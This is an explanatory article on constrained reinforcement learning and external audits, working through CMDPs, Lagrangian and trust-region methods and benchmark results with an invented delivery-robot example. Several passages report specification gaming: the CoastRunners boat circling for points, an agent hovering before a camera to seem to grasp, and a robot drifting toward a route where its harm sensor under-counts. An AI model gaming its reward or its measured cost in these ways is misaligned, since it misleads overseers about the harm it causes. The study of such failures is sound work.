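# Constrained Optimisation and Transparency Audits for Ethical Reinforcement Learning

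## What is a constraint in reinforcement learning, and what would an audit add?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Engineers use it when they can recognise a good outcome but cannot write down the steps that lead to it. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of chess, which has a clear aim but no obvious way to reach it. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) reports that Facebook has used the method to choose which notifications to send, Google to control the cooling of its data centres, and J.P. Morgan to automate parts of its electronic trading. Developers of language models also use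 it.

Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour earns high reward, including behaviour that hurts people. One proposal for preventing this is that the developer states what the system may not do as constraints on its training, separate from the reward. Outsiders then audit what the developer trained the system to pursue, what limits it and how it behaves.

### Agent, policy, return

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number and often zero. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. If the policy involves chance, π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

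Early systems stored the policy as a large table with an entry for every state. Most current ones use a neural network, because there are too many states to list and the agent has to act in states it has never encountered. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, it faced positions that had never come up in its training, and Whittlestone and colleagues judge its moves in those positions to be at least as good as any human expert's.

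An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a game, a delivery or a conversation with a chatbot. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a sense of the scale: with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it needs 17. So discounting favours speed. It also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. The price is a shorter horizon. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 amounts to looking about two seconds ahead, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

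The environment and the policy both involve chance, so the same policy yields different returns in different episodes. Training maximises the average return, called the expected return and written J(π).

### A high score for the wrong thing

All of this assumes that the reward measures what people want. In a well-known case involving the boat-racing game CoastRunners, it did not. Players try to finish the race quickly and, if possible, ahead of the others, but the game's score comes from hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained an agent on that score, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movements to when they reappeared. The agent scored 20 percent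 higher on average than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

This is called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm. They also note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so the specification matters more as algorithms improve.

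Designers trying to write a better reward can easily forget a necessary condition. For the Lego task, the reward would also have to require that the red block's top face is above its bottom face and that the block is lined up with the blue one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) identifies a theoretical obstacle as well. It defines a proxy reward and the true reward as an "unhackable" pair if no change of policy can raise the expected return on the proxy while lowering it on the true reward. Across all stochastic policies, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant, leaving aside the trivial case where both rank every policy alike. Useful unhackable pairs do exist for narrower sets of policies, such as a finite list. These results do not show how often a given proxy goes wrong.

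### The constrained problem

In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer counts unwanted events in a second number, the cost, and sets a limit on it, instead of building every prohibition into the reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) argue in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that for many applications this is more convenient than specifying all behaviour through the reward. Their example is a factory robot arm learning to assemble a new product. Some movements it might try would damage the plant or injure people working nearby.

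The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and action and not on the history before them. The model has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward, a cost and a limit d. Just as J(π) is the expected return, J_C(π) is the expected total of the costs:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

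J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. The task is then to

**maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.**

The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within the limit. If there are several costs, each has its own limit, and the policy must meet them all.

This definition discounts harm as well as reward. With γ at 0.99, a collision at the first step adds 1 to the cost, and a collision a hundred steps later adds about 0.37. Whether later harm should count for less is an ethical question, but here the answer is set by γ, which engineers usually choose for other reasons.

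People choose the reward, the cost and the limit, and the training algorithm takes all of them as given. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the costs as encoding "the aspects of the task we want to constrain" and treats the limit as a specified threshold. In practice, "we" will often be the developer, but a regulator or the system's operator could set the limit without changing the mathematics.

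A constraint also doesn't fix a bad reward. If OpenAI had added a constraint that strictly limited collisions, the boat would presumably have crashed less, but circling the lagoon might still have scored more than finishing the race.

### A delivery robot

In an invented example, a parcel-delivery robot can take two routes to the same door. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and has a 0.10 probability of passing a pedestrian too closely, while the slow route earns 6 and has a probability of 0.01. Each trip is one episode with one decision, so discounting has no effect. Each close pass counts as 1 towards the limit, which is 0.04 expected close passes per trip.

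If the robot always takes the fast route, it earns 10 and breaks the limit. If it always takes the slow one, it earns 6 and uses only a quarter of what the limit allows. The best permitted policy mixes the two. Let p be the probability of taking the fast route. Then

expected cost = 0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09p

expected reward = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

Reward rises with p, so the best policy uses the highest p the limit allows. The cost reaches 0.04 at p = 1/3, so the robot takes the fast route on one trip in three, at random, and earns 7.33 on average. Over 300 trips, that means about 100 fast trips with ten close passes and 200 slow trips with two, for a total of twelve close passes.

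The randomness comes from the constraint. Without a constraint, a problem like this always has a best policy that picks a single action in each state. Kushwaha and colleagues link the need for randomness to having several constraints, but the robot needs it with only one.

The limit matters a great deal to the result:

| Limit (expected close passes a trip) | Share of trips on the fast route | Average reward | Expected close passes in 1,000 trips |
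|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 6.00 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 9 | 6.44 | 20 |
| 0.04 | 1 in 3 | 7.33 | 40 |
| 0.07 | 2 in 3 | 8.67 | 70 |
| 0.10 | all | 10.00 | 100 |

Every row is the correct solution of a CMDP. If the limit is below 0.01, there is no solution, because even the slow route exceeds it. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one policy meets the limits. A limit of zero would make sense for the robot only if the designers also let it stay at the depot.

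### Why the constraint needs checking

Even if the training has worked perfectly and the robot's recorded cost averages 0.04, the pedestrians may be worse off than someone reading that number would think.

The cost might count the wrong thing, because someone had to decide what "too closely" means and how to detect it. Suppose the robot's sensor catches every close pass on the slow route but only half of those on the fast route, where the robot moves quicker. The fast route then appears to cost 0.05, and the best policy on those figures takes it on three trips in four. The recorded cost is exactly 0.04, but the true cost is 0.0775, nearly double the limit, and the average reward has risen to 9. This is specification gaming of the cost instead of the reward. It can happen without anyone intending it, because training steers the robot towards the route where the sensor misses more close passes.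 Krakovna and colleagues describe a related failure, in which people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object and the agent learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

Even with a perfect sensor, the limit of 0.04 would still need to be justified. It permits forty close passes in a thousand trips. The company gets faster deliveries while people on the pavement bear the risk, most of it on the fast route. The optimisation does not assess whether that exchange is fair or whether anyone asked the people who live there.

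The robot on the street may not be running the policy that the documents describe. The developer may have updated it. The figures of 0.10 and 0.01 may come from a simulator, or from before a school opened on the fast route. The robot may also still be learning. Whittlestone and colleagues expect that most deep reinforcement learning systems with a large impact will have to keep learning after deployment, possibly faster than people can follow. A drift from one fast trip in three to one in two raises the robot's expected cost from 0.04 to 0.055.

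Whittlestone and colleagues doubt that limits fixed at the design stage amount to adequate oversight. Their example is a system that adjusts a building's energy use and makes too many small decisions for anyone to practically review, even afterwards. Its designers could have it switch off and alert someone when a level crosses a threshold. They leave open whether that would be enough, or whether developers should hold such systems back until they have more substantive oversight.

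Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four meanings of "safe" in this field: the system performs consistently, it keeps to its constraints, its objective matches the true one, and people can intervene. A CMDP addresses the second of these. They hold that an agent with the wrong objective cannot be safe, however good its algorithm is.

A transparency audit here means that someone outside the developer's team examines what a system is optimised and constrained to do, and checks whether its records and behaviour are consistent with that. This is a working definition and follows no published standard. The auditor must be an outsider because the developer has usually chosen the reward, the cost and the limit, and would otherwise be assessing its own work.

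"Transparency" by itself often has a narrower meaning in the technical literature. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) equates it with interpretability, the ability to see why a system made its choices, and presents a system that shows which of its policies it is using at any moment. With a similar display on the delivery robot, an auditor could see that it was on the fast route because one trip in three goes that way. To learn why it is one in three, the auditor would have to find out who chose 0.04 and how they counted the close passes.

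## How does constrained training differ from penalising bad behaviour?

The simplest way to discourage an unwanted event is to subtract something from the reward each time it happens. For the delivery robot, that means choosing a penalty λ and subtracting it for every close pass. A fast trip is then worth 10 − 0.10λ on average and a slow trip 6 − 0.01λ, and the two tie when

10 − 0.10λ = 6 − 0.01λ, so λ = 4/0.09 ≈ 44.4.

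With a penalty of 44, the best policy takes the fast route every time and averages 0.10 close passes a trip, two and a half times the limit of 0.04. Raising the penalty to 45 makes it best to take the slow route every time, which uses only a quarter of the limit. The best policy within the limit takes the fast route on one trip in three, but no penalty makes it the only optimal policy. At a penalty of exactly 4/0.09 (about 44.4), it is optimal, but so is every other mixture of the two routes, since both routes are worth 5.56 after the penalty.

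In constrained training, the developer sets a limit on harm, such as 0.04 close passes per trip, and training determines the size of the penalty. A developer can't get the best policy within that limit just by picking a penalty to subtract from the reward.

### The multiplier as a price

That penalty is the Lagrange multiplier. With a single constraint, the reward and the cost combine into one expression, the Lagrangian:

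L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The aim is to find the policy for which the smallest value of L, over all λ ≥ 0, is as large as possible. If a policy's cost exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, so increasing λ lowers L without bound, which rules the policy out. If the cost is below the limit, L is smallest when λ = 0, so only the policy's reward counts.

Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as the price of violating the constraint. For the robot, the multiplier of 44.4 is the reward the company gains per unit increase in the limit. When the limit rises from 0.02 to 0.04, the average reward rises from 6.44 to 7.33, a gain of 0.89, which matches 0.02 × 44.4. Once the limit passes 0.10, the multiplier is zero because the robot already takes the fast route every time. A regulator considering a stricter limit could use the multiplier to see how much reward the company would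 lose by protecting pedestrians a little more.

Whether the penalised problem and the constrained problem have the same value is a question of duality. Let h(λ) be the highest L that any policy reaches at a given λ. The best permitted policy keeps its cost within d, so its L is at least as high as its reward, and h(λ) can never fall below the constrained optimum. If the lowest point of h equals the constrained optimum, strong duality holds. For the robot with a limit of 0.04, L is 10 − 0.06λ on the fast route and 6 + 0.03λ on the slow one:

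| λ | L, always fast | L, always slow | h(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 6.00 | 10.00 |
| 30 | 8.20 | 6.90 | 8.20 |
| 44.4 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| 60 | 6.40 | 7.80 | 7.80 |

The lowest point is 7.33, which is exactly what the best permitted policy earns. The right penalty therefore gives the right value, but it still doesn't determine how often to take the fast route.

### When no price works

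Strong duality holds for CMDPs under mild conditions, for instance when the numbers of states and actions are finite. Kushwaha and colleagues take this theorem from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs. One way to see why it holds is to describe each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are then weighted sums of those frequencies, and an agent that randomises can achieve any weighted average of two policies' frequencies. The problem becomes a linear program, and when a linear program has a solution, its optimal value equals that of its dual.

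Neural networks lack this guarantee, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour, and reward and cost depend on the weights in complicated ways. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement isn't negotiable, and shows how they fail in a problem with one variable. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit.

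Suppose the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The correct answer is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.87. A fixed penalty c changes the task to minimising cos x + c·sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x has its worst possible value. No value of c puts the minimum between these two points. Even setting c to the correct Lagrange multiplier for this problem, about 0.58, gives x = π/2.

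Here the two problems also have different values. The best bound that any penalty gives is 0.5, while the true optimum is 0.87. The gap would close if x could vary at random, because choosing 0 half the time and π/2 half the time gives an average of 0.5 for both functions. The robot's mixture of routes works the same way. A robot can randomise between routes fairly easily, but a developer who ships one set of network weights, for a classifier for example, usually can't do the equivalent.

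### Tuning and accountability

Ramirez and colleagues' other two arguments are more practical. Developers can't tell from a penalty coefficient what level of harm will result, so they find an acceptable coefficient by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. In their example, a network must have at least half of its parameters set to zero. They start with one coefficient that leaves 25 percent of the parameters in use and another that leaves 85 percent, and keep halving the interval between them. This takes seven runs to get within one percentage point of the target, whereas a constrained method can solve the same problem in one run.

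They also compare the two approaches on a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class must be at least 70 percent. None of the penalty coefficients they tried brought the average to 70 percent, but the Lagrangian method did, with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. Both tests come from supervised learning, where the data don't change as the model improves, so they are easier than reinforcement learning.

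In an older reinforcement learning experiment, Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to run in a circle while staying inside a narrow strip. With a fixed penalty of 1, the ant ran the circle but spent a great deal of time outside the strip. With a penalty of 5, it stayed inside the strip but never learned to earn any reward.

The remaining argument for constraints is accountability. A constraint sets a limit, such as 0.04 close passes a trip, and anyone with access to the system can check whether it meets that limit. With a penalty of 45, there is no stated limit to check. Lowering the penalty to 44 looks like ordinary tuning, but it increases the robot's close passes tenfold. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must never produce an unsafe response. If it is trained with a penalty, it may produce a few in exchange for being slightly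 more helpful, and nobody has to record that trade-off.

This argument seems right, but it supports publishing a limit and testing against it, not constrained training in particular. A developer could train with a penalty, publish a limit of 0.04, and test the finished robot against it. The public would then have the same claim to check. Constrained training does require the developer to choose a limit before training starts, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish that limit.

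### What can be said for penalties

Fixed penalties are easy to use because they need no extra variables, work with standard training software, and add little computation to each step. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge these advantages. They also accept that penalties may suit negotiable preferences, that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a system that meets its constraint on the training data may not meet it on new data.

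Penalties and constraints also respond differently when the environment becomes safer. Suppose the council widens the pavement on the slow route and the probability of a close pass there falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A robot trained with a penalty of 50 keeps taking the slow route, so pedestrians experience a tenth as many close passes as before. Under a limit of 0.04 close passes a trip, the robot's best policy now takes the fast route on 39 percent of trips instead of 33 percent. Its reward rises from 7.33 to 7.58, but pedestrians still experience 0.04 close passes a trip. The company gets the whole benefit because the constraint gives the robot no incentive to do better than the limit. If each close pass is bad in itself, and not only those above some threshold, a penalty fits the ethics better.

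The constraint works better in the opposite case, where the fast route becomes more dangerous and the slow one stays as it was. The constrained robot has to use the fast route less, while a robot with too small a penalty may use it as much as before.

Penalties also come in another form, which Ramirez and colleagues explicitly leave out of their criticism. The developer can penalise only the excess over the limit. For the robot, this means maximising

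6 + 4p − κ·max(0, 0.09p − 0.03),

where p is again the share of fast trips and κ is the penalty on excess cost. Up to p = 1/3 there is no excess and reward rises with p. Beyond that, each increase in p adds 4 in reward and subtracts 0.09κ. Any κ above 44.4 therefore makes p = 1/3 the unique best choice. A developer who doesn't know the right price can set κ to 100 and still get the right answer. The catch is that the excess is a property of the policy's average cost, so the algorithm has to estimate that average. It can't simply subtract a number after each close pass. And a very large κ amplifies whatever errors the estimate contains.

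### The Lagrangian method, step by step

Most constrained reinforcement learning adjusts the price during training. The basic method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Update the policy to raise its return on the relaxed reward, r − λc.
3. Estimate the policy's expected cost from the recorded episodes. Call the estimate Ĉ.
4. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), and go back to the first step.

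The step size η controls how fast the penalty weight λ changes. λ rises when the constraint is violated and falls, but never below zero, when the constraint is met with room to spare. If η is zero, λ stays constant and the method is a fixed penalty.

Suppose that, in the robot example, η = 100, λ starts at 0, and the policy switches immediately to whichever route is better at the current λ. Always taking the fast route exceeds the limit by 0.06, so λ rises by 6 each round. Always taking the slow route stays 0.03 below the limit, so λ falls by 3 each round. The robot takes the fast route for the first eight rounds, until λ reaches 48, and then switches to the slow route. Two slow rounds lower λ to 45 and then 42, where the robot switches back, and one fast round returns λ to 48. This cycle of two slow rounds and one fast round repeats indefinitely.

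Over a cycle, the robot takes the fast route in one round out of three, which is exactly the best permitted mixture, but each round uses only one route. If the developer stops training and ships the latest policy, the robot will either always take the fast route, at two and a half times the permitted cost, or always take the slow one. To get the right mixture, the developer would have to keep several policies and choose between them at random. The first eight rounds also all exceeded the cost limit.

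A neural network changes gradually and doesn't flip between two routes, but it has a related problem. The multiplier, λ, adds up past excesses. It rises with every update while the cost is above the limit, so it is at its highest when the cost reaches the limit. The cost therefore keeps falling, well below the limit. λ starts to drop once the cost is below the limit, and keeps dropping until the cost is too high again. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) attributes both the unsafe behaviour when multipliers are small and the excessive caution when they are large to this delay, known as dual lag.

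Tuning the step size η helps only up to a point. Achiam and colleagues note that the multiplier can't catch up with violations if the step is too small, and over-corrects if it is too large. Starting with a high multiplier isn't a reliable solution either. In their simplest environments, an initial multiplier of 1,000 kept the agent within the limit but substantially reduced the return. With the ant, the constraint held approximately until around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and violations grew faster than the multiplier could adjust. So a multiplier that was right for a clumsy agent may be far too low once the agent learns a new skill.

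One widely used remedy is a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, borrowed from control engineering. The ordinary update responds only to the accumulated excess, while a PID controller also responds to the present excess and to how fast it is changing, so it can start lowering the penalty before the cost reaches the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) report in *Embedding Safety into RL* that this reduces the oscillation and reaches a permitted policy sooner. Even on the one-variable cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues got the Lagrangian method to find the right answer only with a controller of this kind and enough damping.

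### Constrained policy optimisation

The Lagrangian method is designed to satisfy the constraint when training ends, while constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, is designed to satisfy it after every update. CPO therefore has to estimate whether a new policy will satisfy the constraint before running it.

CPO makes this estimate from the current policy's data. It uses the advantage A(s,a), which is how much more return action a brings in state s than the policy gets there on average. A_C(s,a) is the same thing for cost. If π_k is the current policy, the algorithm looks for a new policy π that solves

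**maximise E[A(s,a)]**

**subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s,a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d**

**and D(π‖π_k) ≤ δ.**

The first line is the surrogate objective, a stand-in for the true return. It averages over the states that the old policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take in them. The second line estimates the new policy's cost in the same way. Both estimates ignore that the new policy will visit different states, so they are reliable only for small changes, and the last line limits the change. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action distributions differ, and the policies within δ of the current one form the trust region.

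Solving this exactly for a neural network would take too much computation. CPO therefore treats the reward and the cost as straight lines near the current parameters θ_k, and the divergence as a quadratic:

**maximise gᵀ(θ − θ_k)**

**subject to c + bᵀ(θ − θ_k) ≤ 0 and ½(θ − θ_k)ᵀH(θ − θ_k) ≤ δ**

Here g and b are the directions in which reward and cost rise fastest, c is the current cost minus the limit, and H describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes with its parameters. With one constraint, this problem has a closed-form solution. The solution includes a multiplier, but CPO calculates it from scratch at each update, so there is no accumulated penalty to reduce later.

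CPO has two safeguards against errors. If the current policy has overshot the constraint so far that no step inside the trust region would satisfy it, CPO ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as much as possible. CPO also runs a line search after any proposal, checking the step against the sampled estimates and shortening it until the estimated constraint holds.

Suppose, for simplicity, that one update can change the robot's share of fast trips by at most 0.05. Starting from a share of 0.20, CPO moves to 0.25, 0.30 and then 0.333, where it stops because the cost has reached the limit. It finds the mixture directly, which the oscillating multiplier could not do. Starting from 0.60, no permitted policy is within one update, so the recovery step lowers the share to 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and then 0.35. The next update reaches one third. The cost in this example is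 a straight line, so the approximation is exact. On a harder problem it would not be, and the robot would have to estimate the slope from a limited number of trips.

### What the CPO bound promises

Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as guaranteeing near-satisfaction of the constraint at each iteration. The formal statement is an upper limit on the cost after an update that solves the surrogate problem exactly:

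J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

The number ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The bound contains 1 − γ twice because errors add up over time and because a slightly different policy reaches increasingly different states.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the second term is

0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140.

If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, even for an agent that does something harmful at every step. The bound allows the total to exceed the limit by 140, so it rules out nothing. Reducing that excess to 1 would require a δ nearly twenty thousand times smaller, and training would hardly progress. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that an update with the full theoretical guarantee takes steps that are too small in practice. Their experiments used γ = 0.995, which loosens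 the bound further. With the same ε, the allowed excess is about 563 and the largest possible total is 200.

The formula gives the worst case, and typical CPO updates violate the constraints by far less. But the word "guarantee" shouldn't reassure anyone about a particular system unless the developer has calculated the worst case for that system. The practical version of CPO also adds estimation errors that the formula doesn't include.

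### The early experiments

The evidence that CPO works comes from simulation, where Achiam and colleagues tested it on two tasks. In one, the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a much narrower strip. In the other, it earned 10 for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. Both tasks used a simple point and an ant as agents, and the circle task also used a humanoid. The limits ranged from 0.1 expected bombs for the point collecting apples to a total cost of 10 for the ant and the humanoid in the circle task.

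CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations, and almost exactly on it in the two point tasks. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually satisfied the constraint by the end of training but violated it earlier. But in four of the five combinations, the comparison used a more cautious version of the cost, which adds the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. Training on this stricter cost almost offset the effect of CPO's approximation errors on the true cost. Without it, CPO narrowly violated the constraint.

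In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a benchmark for constrained reinforcement learning with a set of standard algorithms for comparison. Its developers concluded that their baseline results showed "a need for stronger and/or better-tuned algorithms" (quoted by Kushwaha and colleagues). Belouadah and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that simpler methods can match or beat trust-region methods such as CPO, despite their weaker theory. That encouraged the use of Lagrangian methods, and much of the later research has been on reducing their oscillation.

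### C-TRPO and CSPO

Milosevic and colleagues say that CPO oscillates around the limit in practice because its estimates of the cost are noisy and because the constraint has no effect on an update until the policy is already close to the limit. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, adds a barrier to the measure of distance between policies so that the trust region contains only policies within the limit. As a policy's expected cost approaches the limit, its distance from the current policy goes to infinity, so no allowed step can reach the limit.

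With a logarithmic barrier, the added distance depends only on the ratio between the room left before the update and the room left after it. Suppose each update may use up half the remaining room. The robot starting at a share of 0.20 has an expected cost of 0.028, which is 0.012 below the limit. It moves to a share of 0.267, then 0.300, then 0.317, approaching but never reaching one third, where its expected cost would equal the limit. CPO goes all the way to the limit, where a small error is enough to cross it.

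With exact calculations and a safe starting policy, C-TRPO would never violate the constraint during training. In practice it has to estimate the costs, so a policy can still exceed the limit. The algorithm then takes a recovery step much like CPO's. Milosevic and colleagues judge algorithms partly by cost regret, which adds up the excess over the limit across all of training, so periods below the limit don't offset periods above it. They report that C-TRPO has fewer violations than common alternatives, with competitive returns.

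CSPO, from Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the multiplier but adds a correction that applies only while the cost is over the limit. The effective price becomes

λ + α·w·max(0, excess),

where w is roughly one over the squared steepness of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters. Where the cost is steep, a small change in the parameters is enough to bring it down, so the correction is gentle. Where it is flat, the correction is strong. The setting α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that the correction aims to remove at once. If the robot takes the fast route on 60 percent of trips, its excess is 0.024. With α = 0.3, and ignoring the pull of the reward, the correction brings the share down to 52 percent and the excess to 0.0168. As soon as the cost is within the limit, the extra term disappears, so it doesn't leave a high price behind in the way that λ does.

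Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other algorithms on Safety Gymnasium, a 2023 benchmark. The eleven included PPO-Lag, a standard Lagrangian method, and EPO, a penalty method in which a separate network adapts the penalty. In five tasks, simulated bodies had to move forward without going too fast. In four navigation tasks, a vehicle or a point had to reach goals without entering unsafe regions. The cost limit was 25 in every task. These are the averages over the last 100 rounds of training in the navigation tasks, with the return first and the cost second.

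| Task | PPO-Lag | CPO | C-TRPO | EPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.65 / 34.8 | 0.14 / 24.2 | 0.70 / 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.70 / 26.8 | 26.67 / 27.4 | 23.07 / 28.3 | 25.05 / 25.2 | 27.11 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 9.05 / 24.1 | 7.02 / 25.0 | 6.50 / 28.9 | 6.38 / 24.3 | 10.15 / 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 21.78 / 22.0 | 22.58 / 26.9 | 19.34 / 24.8 | 20.19 / 24.6 | 23.79 / 23.7 |

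Of these five, only CSPO stays within the limit on all four tasks. C-TRPO exceeds it on three, by as much as 39 percent, although it stays well below the limit on all five locomotion tasks. C-TRPO's theory predicts no violations, so this result suggests that the main difficulty is estimating the cost when harm comes from occasional encounters with a hazard rather than from steady speeding.

Penalty methods also do better in the table than the theory suggested. EPO stays within the limit on three of the four tasks and exceeds it by 0.2 on the other. Across all nine tasks, it complies on eight, though it usually earns less reward than CSPO. IPO, which uses a fixed penalty factor, exceeds the limit on eight of the nine. In practice, it may be more useful to classify methods by whether their penalty weight adapts than by what they are called.

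CSPO's developers produced these figures from five training runs per algorithm. They set α to 0.85 for locomotion tasks and 0.3 for navigation tasks, but used one group of settings throughout for most of the competing algorithms. CSPO also doesn't always earn the most reward among algorithms that stay within the cost limit. On HalfCheetah, it earned a reward of 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, while C-TRPO earned 2,749 at almost the same cost.

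### Violations during training

An average at the end of training can hide many earlier violations. Belouadah and colleagues therefore also counted how often each multiplier-based algorithm exceeded the limit and how long it took to recover. They measured recovery time in epochs of 20,000 steps of experience.

| Task | Epochs to recover, PPO-Lag | Epochs to recover, CSPO | Violations, PPO-Lag | Violations, CSPO |
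|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 7.1 | 3.1 | 112 | 66 |
| PointButton | 5.1 | 3.7 | 83 | 104 |
| CarGoal | 7.2 | 4.2 | 141 | 117 |
| CarButton | 11.8 | 4.5 | 214 | 116 |
| Ant | 14.0 | 5.2 | 122 | 123 |
| Humanoid | 9.7 | 4.9 | 140 | 101 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.3 | 8.2 | 110 | 40 |
| Hopper | 20.7 | 2.3 | 83 | 13 |
| Swimmer | 8.7 | 4.4 | 28 | 20 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lag on every task, and far faster on Hopper. However, it violated the limit more often than PPO-Lag on PointButton and just as often on Ant. APPO, an older method that adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier, recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah.

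A policy's final average cost reveals little about how often it broke the limit during training. On Ant, CSPO finished with a cost of 24.5, just inside the limit, after 123 violations. These appear to be counted in epochs, out of 500, which would mean about 2.5 million steps under policies whose measured cost was too high. Some violations are unavoidable when an algorithm aims for the limit itself, because ordinary variation will push the cost over it. A developer can allow for this by training to a lower limit than the one that matters, though this sacrifices some reward.

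In a simulator, those 2.5 million steps hurt nobody, and the developer can discard every policy but the last. But Whittlestone and colleagues expect many influential systems to keep learning after deployment. A robot that did so on the pavement would expose pedestrians to each of the intermediate policies as well.

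## How hard is a hard constraint?

Even if training works perfectly, the constraint in a CMDP limits only the average cost, and an average can hide some very bad days. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 trips a day, and treat each day as one episode. The limit of 0.04 close passes a trip then becomes 4 a day. These three invented robots all meet it exactly:

| Robot | Close passes | Average per day | Days with more than 10 | Average over the worst tenth of days |
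|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4 or 5 a day, equally often | 4 | none | 5 |
| B | 40 on one day in 10, otherwise none | 4 | 10% | 40 |
| C | 100 on one day in 25, otherwise none | 4 | 4% | 40 |

Robots B and C might cause all their close passes on market days, when the street is crowded. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, describe the same problem with two policies whose costs are normally distributed with the same mean but different variances. If the system fails above some high level of cost, the policy with the larger variance fails more often, but a limit on expected cost does not distinguish between them.

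A limit on the average does restrict single days a little. Because the number of close passes is never negative, a robot that averages at most 4 a day can have 40 or more on at most 10 percent of its days, and 100 or more on at most 4 percent. These bounds come from Markov's inequality, and robots B and C reach them exactly.

An average limit has the advantage of requiring little knowledge. The developer needs only an accurate count of close passes over enough trips, in conditions like those the robot will meet, and can do without a model of the street. If the conditions change, the old average is no longer reliable. Most stronger guarantees require the developer to know more.

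### Chance constraints and CVaR

A chance constraint limits how often an episode may go badly. If C is the total cost of an episode, the constraint is

**P(C > d) ≤ δ.**

With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, at most 5 percent of days may have more than ten close passes. Robot B breaks this constraint. Robot C's bad days are much worse, but it satisfies the constraint because the constraint limits only how often bad days occur.

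An ordinary CMDP can express the constraint if failure can happen only once in an episode, as when a spacecraft crashes on landing. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the developer sets the cost to 1 when the agent enters a failure state and to 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is essentially the probability of failure. With discounting, the expected cost understates that probability because later crashes count for less. If γ is 0.99, a limit of 0.01 would allow the agent to crash at step 100 in 2.7 percent of episodes.

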